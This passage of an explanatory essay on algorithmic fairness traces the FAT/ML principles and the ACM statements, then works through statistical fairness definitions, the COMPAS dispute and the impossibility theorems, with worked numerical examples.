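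The word "unjust" implies that some gaps are acceptable. At the imaginary bank, more of group B would default, so even a lender with perfect foresight would approve fewer people in B. FAT/ML gave no test for deciding whether that gap is unjust. US employment law has a test, business necessity, which judges apply.

The seminar had not settled the matter either. Barocas and Michael Hay, another of the thirteen, belonged to a working group on structural discrimination, which discussed whether the operator of an algorithm should correct for bias in the data, and whether the correction would only add the operator's own bias. According to the report by Abiteboul and colleagues, the members kept returning to this point and recognised that they were repeating old arguments about affirmative action.

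Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, proposes that an algorithm's decisions be justified only by reasons that every reasonable person could share, an idea that political philosophers call public reason. A bank might tell a refused applicant that its model has predicted well in the past, that its credit test is scientifically rigorous or that God guided the decision, and the applicant could reject each of these reasons. Binns's standard rules out some justifications, such as those for favouring tenants of one religion. It helps less when both sides believe in equal treatment but disagree about whether it means equal approvals or equal errors, and Binns admits that philosophers dispute what the shared principles are.

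Rohde, who compared three sets of principles for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, objected instead that fairness is "merely a comparative concept" and that a decision can violate everybody's rights equally. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) turned this objection into satire. Its fictional company uses an algorithm to find old people with few social ties, whom its drones collect for processing into food. An audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) and between 0.7% and 33.3% of every other group. The engineers make the system "fair" by adding data on 3,000 more people. The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6%, but the company now kills a larger share of every other group, and all the rates lie between 41% and 57%.

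The satire is a valid criticism of the fairness principle if the principle treats an impact as wrong only when a comparison between groups reveals it. That is the natural reading, since "when comparing" seems to qualify both "discriminatory" and "unjust". The satire is less convincing as a criticism of the whole document, because the duty to reduce harm applies whether or not groups differ, and developers must also describe realistic worst cases for individuals and society. Still, Rohde was right that the text doesn't mention human rights or systems that nobody should build.

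### The social impact statement, filled in for a bank

Developers should work through the statement at least three times: at the design stage, before launch and after launch. They should publish it at launch. The table shows what the imaginary bank might write about its loan-screening tool.

| Principle | What the developer must answer | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for harm, and who can change the system? | The head of consumer lending can suspend the tool. Refused applicants can appeal to her office. When the bank retires the tool, it will delete the scores. |
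| Explainability | How much can you explain, and which data can you disclose? | Each refusal letter gives the two factors that counted most against the applicant. Applicants can see and correct their records. The training data are the bank's own loans from the past five years. |
| Accuracy | What errors do you expect, and what is the worst case? | Staff checked 500 random records by hand and found mistakes in 15, or 3%. Lowering every stated income by 5% changes 4% of decisions, so a loan officer reviews cases near the cut-off. |
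| Auditability | Can outsiders test the system without manipulating it? | A university team can submit invented applications through an API. The public cannot, because applicants could use it to learn which answers get a loan. |
| Fairness | Which groups might gain or lose, and what do errors do to each? | Of people who would have repaid, the tool refuses 5% in group A and 10% in group B. Of those who would default, it approves 40% in A and 30% in B. |

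The last entry follows an explicit instruction to calculate error rates for different sub-populations and to separate false positives from false negatives. It is the hardest to complete. At the design stage there is no tool to test, so the bank can only ask people who know local lending whom the tool might harm. Before launch, the bank can run the tool on old loans and check its predictions against who repaid. But its loan officers had approved all these borrowers, so the results may not hold for people they turned away.

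After launch, the bank could learn about such people by approving one in fifty at random and seeing whether they repaid. This would be an experiment on people, and some would end up with debts they could not pay. The bank would also have to record or guess its applicants' race. So a developer who follows the instruction needs guidance on human experimentation and privacy, which the group had left out.

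If the bank publishes its figures of 5% and 10%, it has completed this part of the statement, because the instruction is only to calculate the rates and "assess the potential differential impacts". The instruction sets no limit on the gap between the rates. The principle itself is stricter, since it requires developers to *ensure* that there are no unjust impacts.

The principles also ask developers of automated tools to use a "fairness-aware data mining algorithm", one that limits differences between groups, and refer them to the FAT/ML website for examples. Different algorithms equalise different statistics, so a bank, for example, has to choose which one to equalise. Diakopoulos and Friedler wanted developers to publish their criteria as well as their results. Readers could then see that the bank had chosen, say, equal approval rates, and object.

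### The ACM's versions of 2017 and 2022

In January 2017 the ACM's US policy council issued seven principles of its own, and in May its European counterpart joined it in a statement. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) lists the principles as awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance (a record of where the training data came from), auditability, and validation and testing.

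The two lists have much in common, but the ACM may not have taken its list from FAT/ML. Garfinkel helped lead the working group responsible for the ACM's principles. In *A Peek at Proprietary Algorithms* (American Scientist, 2017), he writes that the ACM modelled them on the fair information practices that privacy regulators had developed over forty years.

The ACM addressed more people than FAT/ML did, including regulators, users and the institutions that buy or run a system. It held institutions responsible for decisions even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithm reached them. It said institutions should routinely test whether a model causes "discriminatory harm", but only encouraged them to publish the results, and it had no separate fairness principle. Rohde praised the ACM for addressing a broader audience but found its demands abstract. She considered the social impact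 statement the main strength of the FAT/ML text because it tells developers what to do.

The ACM's next version, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (lead authors Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), has nine principles. It begins with whether an organisation should build a system at all. Designers need authorisation, knowledge of the field, a scientific basis for the system and acceptance by the people it affects. Systems that infer personality from photographs of faces fail this test, and the mulching company would too. One principle covers privacy, which the FAT/ML group had left out, along with security. Another covers carbon emissions.

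The 2022 statement adds that an organisation should weigh false positives against false negatives according to the setting. In some medical uses a false negative, such as a missed illness, does much more harm than a false positive, while in criminal justice a false positive can put an innocent person in prison. The organisation should also routinely carry out impact assessments, with particular attention to discriminatory harm. Baeza-Yates and Matthews did not expect market forces to bring this about and called for public policies to require or at least encourage it.

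### Who used the principles, and whom did they bind?

The recorded users of the FAT/ML principles are mostly scholars and teachers. Friedler presented them at Princeton in a series co-sponsored by CITP, the university's technology-policy centre. An open casebook, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, includes them. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI also lists them, but the entry gives no use cases, and the OECD says it does not vet or endorse entries. The ACM's 2017 list, however, had at least one corporate user. Garfinkel reports that Legal Robot, a start-up that analyses contracts, used it as the framework for a public transparency report.

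A company that ignores the principles suffers no penalty. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines, including these, and answered "No, most often not" to the question of whether such guidelines affect developers' decisions. Hagendorff argued that companies like ethics guidelines partly as a way to suggest to legislators that binding laws are unnecessary.

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment that supports his doubts. When 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers were given moral dilemmas from their work, the experiment found no evidence that the ACM's code of ethics influenced their decisions. The result counts against general codes that developers are expected to remember and apply. It is less relevant to the social impact statement, which should include named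 people, plans and published error rates.

The FAT/ML group left some terms "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles would apply broadly. Developers were to interpret these terms in context and discuss them again at each stage. Wolfgang Nejdl, another participant at Dagstuhl, had already given a short talk on whether five principles could guide the use of big data. He thought they could serve as general guidelines but not as effective constraints, because the possible situations were too diverse and the aims too often in conflict.

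There is good reason to use open terms such as "unjust", because no single limit on the gap in error rates would suit a hospital, a court and a music service. Laws use open terms too, and "business necessity" is hardly more precise. But a court decides whether an employer has shown business necessity, whereas under the FAT/ML principles the developer interprets "unjust" and then reports on itself. Under Binns's definition of accountability, a decision-maker may face a sanction if its justification is inadequate. The group's definition includes justification but no sanction, which seems a more serious weakness than the vagueness.

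Earlier in 2016, in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Diakopoulos had called himself "enough of a pragmatist not to expect voluntary compliance" where disclosure would embarrass an organisation. He looked to regulations that would require disclosure, or at least routine audits. He argued that such rules need not expose trade secrets, since cities publish restaurants' inspection scores without publishing their recipes. He hoped that his list of things to disclose, which included rates of false positives and false negatives, could help regulators design the rules.

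When the Technology Review article reached an Italian mailing list, where it is archived as *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*, the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli complained that its title treated algorithms as accountable when their developers were. The group started from the same premise as Nardelli. Claudio Agosti, another subscriber, objected to the whole approach. He argued that rules of this kind make centralised systems respectable and help their owners keep a monopoly on data. He wanted people to choose and modify the algorithms that sort information for them. That might work for a news feed, but a bank will not let applicants choose how it scores them.

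### Model cards and impact assessments

Two kinds of document now serve some of the purposes of the social impact statement. The first is the model card, a short report that accompanies a trained model, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). The template, reproduced in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), has sections for intended and unsuitable uses, data, measures of performance, and ethical considerations. Developers report results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as women of a particular race. The proposal included two completed cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments (*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, 2022).

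A model card resembles the accuracy and fairness parts of the social impact statement, though the resemblance alone does not prove that Mitchell and her colleagues got the idea there. The card covers less of the responsibility part. Other people may adapt a model for purposes its developer never considered, and the card gives an address for questions about the model but no way for someone refused a loan to appeal.

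Model cards became common, but many are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of the cards, the limitations section in 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), looked at 100 cards for models of many types and sizes. More than 90% described the model's architecture, while about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Developers tend to leave out the parts that take extra testing or show a model's faults. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores having a language model write the cards. This could save developers work, but somebody still has to test the model on each group.

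The other kind of document is the algorithmic impact assessment. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) counts the social impact statement as one, along with the AI Now Institute's 2018 framework for public agencies. Both have a precedent in environmental law, which requires US agencies to study the effects of major projects in advance.

Sonia Katyal's law-review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* draws on the FAT/ML text and on environmental law to design a "human impact statement" for companies. A company would identify the populations a system might affect and study how statistical error affects each one, a step Katyal takes from the FAT/ML text. It would then look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less, as in the last step of a disparate-impact case. Katyal would also separate the algorithm's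 designers from the people responsible for reducing its disparate impact, so that designers do not assess themselves.

*Assembling Accountability*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, calls impact assessment promising because it links an account of possible harms to the people who must remedy them. But it also warns that if organisations assess themselves using narrow technical measures, the people harmed may have no way to contest the result.

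The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted three months before the Dagstuhl seminar, already requires an organisation to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Automated lending decisions can qualify. The organisation must describe the processing, show that it is necessary, identify the risks and explain how it will reduce them. A bank in Europe may therefore have to write much of what the FAT/ML group asked for. But its customers have no right to read the assessment, and Katyal notes that organisations do not have to publish these assessments or let outside researchers review them.

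## How is a comparison between demographic groups turned into a test of fairness?

The FAT/ML principles called for developers to compare a system's impacts across demographics but didn't specify a statistic. Researchers have proposed more than twenty. Most of the well-known ones are short equations that require some rate to be equal in every group, and an auditor with the right records can check them in minutes. Although these equations look alike, a tool can almost never satisfy all of them when the groups have different base rates.

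Imagine a tool that predicts which defendants the police will arrest again within two years. It assesses 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and flags some of them as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged, and arrested again (true positives) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
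| Flagged, but not arrested again (false positives) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Correct flags as a share of all flags (precision) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Y = 1 means that a person is arrested again, and Y = 0 means that they are not. Ŷ = 1 means that the tool flags the person. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the tool flags, where the bar means "given".

### Equal rates of decisions

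Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

The tool fails this test because it flags 50% of A and 20% of B. An auditor can run the test without knowing what happened to anyone afterwards, which helps where outcomes are slow to appear. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considered the test well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may favour proportional selection. She found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

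Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the four-fifths rule of US employment regulators into a formula of the same family. This is the work that Friedler presented in Montréal. By their definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group) ÷ P(favourable decision | advantaged group) ≤ 0.8

For a defendant, the favourable decision is to stay unflagged. The tool leaves 50% of A and 80% of B unflagged, a ratio of 0.625, so it has disparate impact against A. The result can depend on whether the analyst counts the people flagged or those left unflagged. If a tool flagged 10% of one group and 5% of another, 90% and 95% would stay unflagged. That ratio of 0.95 would pass the test, although the first group is flagged at twice the rate of the second.

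Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact. Their main theorem links disparate impact to how well group membership can be predicted. Someone who sees only the tool's flags could guess "A" for everyone flagged and "B" for everyone else. They would be wrong about the 50% of A who were not flagged and the 20% of B who were, an average error of 35%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The theorem shows that if a tool has disparate impact, somebody could use its data to guess group membership with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favourable decision. In this example, that limit is about 44%. An auditor who cannot see an employer's algorithm can therefore test the applicants' data. If nobody can predict race that well from the data, no algorithm that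 uses only those data will break the 80% limit.

The ratio spread far beyond employment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) calls it a general convention across fairness research.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raised two objections to demographic parity, both from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender could select borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass if it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. If 500 people in A and 200 in B will be arrested again, a perfect tool would flag only those people. A tool that had to flag 350 in each group would miss at least 150 people in A who will be arrested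 again and flag at least 150 in B who will not.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people with the same outcome. Equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this means equal true positive rates, and the tool passes because the rate is 80% in each group. With y = 0, it means equal false positive rates, and the tool fails because the rates are 20% and 5%. A tool that makes no errors always passes both tests.

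Equal opportunity is a weaker version that applies only to people with the good outcome. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, so Y = 1 meant repaying, and people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in every group. For defendants, the good outcome is Y = 0. The tool leaves 80% of defendants with Y = 0 unflagged in A and 95% in B, so it violates equal opportunity. An analyst who copied the loan formula without reversing it would compare true positive rates instead and wrongly pass the tool. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology", which here can change the result of the test.

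Both criteria require only each person's group, prediction and outcome, so an auditor can apply them to a secret algorithm. Hardt and colleagues also proved that two situations with different causes can produce identical statistics. People might call one situation fair and the other unfair, but no test that uses only group, prediction and outcome can distinguish them.

### Equal meaning of a prediction

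A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. Predictive parity requires the same precision in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B)

The tool passes, since 80% of its flags are correct in both groups.

Many tools give a score rather than a flag. Calibration within groups requires that among people with score s, a share s has the outcome, whatever their group:

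P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s

Chouldechova's version leaves out the final "= s", so a given score must correspond to the same risk in both groups but need not be a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, gave a practical argument for calibration. If a score of 0.6 corresponded to a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in the other, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group.

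A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or more, and only the scores 0.6 and 0.9 occur in that range. If half the flagged people in one group have a score of 0.9, the precision for that group is 75%. If only a quarter of the flagged people in the other group do, the precision is 67.5%. Predictive parity can also hold without calibration. In the example with groups A and B, flagged people are arrested again at the same rate in both groups, but 20% of the unflagged people in A are arrested again, compared with 5% in B.

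### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 these distinctions became the subject of a public dispute over COMPAS, risk-scoring software that the company Northpointe sold to US courts and prisons. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software gives each a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS made mistakes with black and white defendants at about the same rate "but in very different ways".

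For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept only those given before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75%. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that the score predicted this. They treated every score above "low" (5 or more) as a flag.

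| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica objected that the errors differed by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones not to have been flagged.

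Northpointe replied that the test was racially neutral because its flags were right about 60% of the time for both races. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the company had designed COMPAS to achieve this, and argued that a test that is correct equally often for all groups cannot be biased. Flores and colleagues defended the tool on slightly different grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal for probation officers. They found COMPAS well calibrated and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics.

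So ProPublica required equal error rates, Northpointe required predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues required calibration. Their calculations could all be correct at the same time. Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and preferred to flag only scores of 8 or more, but Chouldechova found that error rates still differed widely between groups at that cut-off.

### Why the criteria conflict

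Chouldechova showed that the error rates had to differ in some way. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them will reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of these people. If PPV (positive predictive value, another name for precision) is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

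FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. Precision and false negative rates are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the first factor, the odds of the outcome, which are four times as high in A.

A designer can equalise any two of the three rates but not all three. For instance, the tool could keep its 80% precision and cut A's false positive rate to 5%, but it would then flag only 125 people in A and catch 100 of the 500 who will be arrested again. All three rates can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the second case, the false positive rate is zero in every group, even if the tool misses some people.

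The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. On ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and this ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63. COMPAS also caught a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended, which contributes 1.38, and its flags were slightly more precise for them, which contributes 0.85. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would still have been 63% higher for black defendants. ProPublica was right in its headline that some disparity in errors was inevitable, but the disparity could have been smaller or taken a different form.

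Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. In place of error rates they compared averages. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class means the same for people with the outcome. A score can satisfy both of these and calibration within groups in only two cases:

- The available data allow perfect prediction.
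- The groups have equal base rates.

Algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x is below 1, x and y determine p, so both groups must have the same base rate. Otherwise x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

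The example illustrates the theorem if flagged people receive a score of 0.8, unflagged people in A receive 0.2, and unflagged people in B receive 0.05. These scores are calibrated. But the average score of people who will not be arrested again is 0.32 in A and about 0.09 in B, and the average score of people who will be arrested again is 0.68 in A and 0.65 in B.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by intuition. Equal base rates are an exception, but they guarantee only one solution, which is to give everybody the same score. That solution is useless for telling people apart, so Kleinberg and colleagues went on to ask how to find more informative ones.

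Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict as well. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this pair because it is important in current practice. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their flagging rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by the gap between the true and false positive rates. The flagging rates are therefore equal only if the base rates are equal or if the tool flags people who will reoffend exactly as often as people who won't.

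### What happens when somebody equalises the errors

If a court insisted on equalized odds in the example, it could raise B's false positives from 40 to 160, which is 20% of the 800 people in B who are not arrested again. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. But the tool would flag 320 people in B, of whom 160 would be arrested again, so the precision in B would fall from 80% to 50%.

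Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this without retraining the tool. Their method changes some of the existing predictions at random, with different probabilities in each group. Solving a small optimisation problem gives the best probabilities. Here the court would keep 96% of the flags in group B and add a flag to 16% of the unflagged people there, chosen by lottery. That removes 8 flags and adds 128, and about 122 of the new flags are wrong. If the court has only the flags to work with, the lottery cannot make the tool more accurate for group A, so the court has to make it less accurate for group B.

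Hardt and colleagues saw this as a useful incentive for the decision-maker to collect better data on the group it predicts badly, since it loses accuracy until it does. That argument works for a lender, which loses money on its errors. But a court does not suffer the consequences of a wrong flag, and the extra false positives would harm people in B who have nothing to do with the tool's weakness in A. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies other cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

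A court with a detailed score has better options than a lottery. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. This made predictive parity worse, as the identity requires, but it did so by making flags on black defendants more reliable rather than by adding wrong ones. Chouldechova told ProPublica that "you would have to treat people differently", and reading the same score differently by race would be close to race-norming. Northpointe declined to comment on the research, and Broward County made no changes.

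Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect sentences under a deliberately simple rule, in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and others get the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If a flag added twelve months in jail, the COMPAS figures would give black defendants who do not reoffend about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not. If a flag instead brought help, such as a place in a job programme, the same gap would favour the black defendants.

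### Individuals, counterfactuals and subgroups

Some researchers wanted definitions that protect people whom a group average can hide. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. They start from a distance d(x, y) that states how much two people differ for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each decision, and D measures how far apart the probabilities of two people are. The requirement is

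D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

If two defendants are 0.1 apart and the tool flags one with probability 0.7, it must flag the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule because it flags one person with certainty and does not flag another who is almost identical but just below the line. The classifier therefore has to decide partly at random.

Individual fairness depends on how the distance between people is defined. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, but they called justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They also proved that individual fairness produces demographic parity between two groups only if the groups as a whole are close together under the chosen distance. People who disagree about whether a difference in base rates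 is legitimate will therefore disagree about the distance too.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asked what the tool would have predicted if the same person had belonged to another group. Write A for the protected attribute, a for the person's actual group and a′ for another one, X for the person's other recorded features, and U for background factors that nobody observes. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every value y,

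P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

To calculate the right-hand side, the analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations that describe what causes what. The analyst first infers the likely values of U from the person's record, then changes A to a′ in the equations, and finally works out what X, and then the prediction, would have been.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that notices that owners of red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer prices by colour and ignores race, it overcharges careful drivers of that race. The insurer may have to use race to avoid this discrimination, because a linear model with both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference for red that race explains,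 leaving the part that reflects aggression.

Kusner and colleagues thought their definition made the impossibility results irrelevant. If race affects who gets arrested, they argued, arrests are the wrong thing to predict, even if the forecast is perfect, and the tool should predict from things that race does not cause. In the example, the tool would no longer predict Y. The conflict then disappears because the new target is unrelated to the group. But the court has to believe the causal model, and people who disagree about why base rates differ will also disagree about the model's equations.

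Critics also claimed that counterfactual fairness was basically demographic parity. Ricardo Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, disputed this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). If nothing in the model causes a person's race, a predictor that uses only things unaffected by race will give every race the same average result, as demographic parity requires. But a predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, an insurer could surcharge the aggressive drivers of one race and an equal share of the careful drivers of another. The surcharge rates would match, but many drivers would have paid a different price had they belonged to the other race.

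In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues kept the group comparison but applied it to many more groups. They imagined a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that selects every black man and every white woman. It selects half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes demographic parity on both, although it selects no black women and no white men.

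Their remedy, subgroup fairness, covers every group that one can define by combining protected attributes in some agreed way. For demographic parity, each such group g must satisfy

(share of the population in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. Black men make up a quarter of the imaginary population and their rate is 50 points above the average, so the product is 0.125. A group with the same gap and 1% of the population would score only 0.005. The weighting spares auditors from chasing noise in tiny groups, but it also lets a tool treat a tiny group very differently. Kearns and colleagues did not demand fairness for every conceivable group, because one could then complain on behalf of "the people the tool got wrong".

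Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem for which nobody expects a fast general solution. Because ordinary machine-learning methods often handle such problems in practice, the team set up the search for a fair classifier as a game. A learner proposes a classifier, an auditor looks for the subgroup it treats worst, and the learner adjusts. On a dataset about crime in US communities with 18 protected attributes, this roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large set of subgroups while keeping useful accuracy. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments by members of the team, which found that common fairness methods often satisfy the test for each attribute separately but fail it badly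 for combinations.

### What researchers concluded

In his tutorial at the first FAT\* conference, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, Narayanan (2018) told computer scientists to stop looking for the one true definition of fairness. He thought the growing number of definitions was "to be celebrated, not shunned", because each carries different values and mathematics cannot settle a moral dispute. According to a viewer's notes, *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), he explained that different people care about different rates. A judge may look at precision, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate.

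The notes also list Narayanan's reasons why base rates may differ between groups: the records may measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes; past prejudice may have left one group poorer; or the groups may really differ. The difference between arrests and crimes matters for COMPAS, because Narayanan accepted that its scores were unbiased in the statistician's sense only as predictions of arrest.

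Verma and Rubin (2018) made the same point in *Fairness Definitions Explained* by testing a single classifier for loan applications against the main definitions. The classifier failed demographic parity but passed predictive parity and a conditional version of demographic parity, which compares only applicants who are alike in certain legitimate respects. The choice of definition can therefore determine whether a classifier is judged fair. For this reason, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* recommends that studies report several measures together with the loss of accuracy. It also cites a 2026 study of hiring data in which resampling made the usual measures look equal, while audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

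Other researchers asked how much the impossibility results matter if near-equality between groups is enough. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets that loosened the criteria slightly and found many models that nearly satisfied theoretically incompatible criteria at the same time. It concludes that the conflict is often smaller in practice than the theorems imply.

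A bound in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) helps to reconcile this with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a score can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. For a calibrated score, at least one of the two gaps in balance must be at least as large as the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error, meaning its average distance from what actually happened. In the example, base rates differ by 0.3 and the average error in A is 0.32, so one gap must be at least 0.096. If base rates differed by two percentage points, the minimum would be about 0.006, which few people would notice. Near-compatibility therefore helps much more when groups have similar base rates than when their base rates are far apart, as they often are in the cases people argue about.

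*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) surveys ways to change the problem. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that a judge can sometimes use calibrated scores to make decisions with equal error rates. Chouldechova's identity still applies to those decisions, so a flag will be more reliable in one group than in the other. Jung and colleagues considered people who decide whether to commit a crime partly in response to the rule. If the evidence about guilt has the same distribution in every group, the rule that minimises crime also has equal error rates. This assumption is strong where policing is uneven.

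All these criteria are applied as if the measured rates were exact, which is reasonable when a group has a thousand people but misleading when it has twenty. Suppose a subgroup of B contains 20 people who will not be arrested again, and the tool wrongly flags three of them. That rate is 15%, three times the rate for B as a whole. But even if the subgroup's true rate were 5%, chance would produce three or more wrong flags in about one in thirteen such groups. An auditor who checks hundreds of combinations of race, sex and age will therefore find many disparities that are due only to chance.

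*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and Bonchi, 2025) therefore replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test that depends on the size of the group. For large groups it uses a Wald test, which compares the observed gap with the expected sampling error. This approximation is unreliable for small groups, so the paper instead calculates the range of rates that are plausible given the few available cases. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), adds that fixed thresholds also miss real disparities in large groups, where even a modest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. His method gives the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Below a certain size, the data cannot show that a tool is unfair, however it treats the group, so passing the test is not evidence that the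 tool is fair.

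## What does comparing groups leave out?

A larger sample would solve the problem Ferrara describes, but it would not satisfy critics who think that comparing groups measures too little or the wrong thing, even with perfect data. Some of them object to the formulas themselves and others to how people use them. Several of their objections also apply to the alternatives.

### The institution around the model

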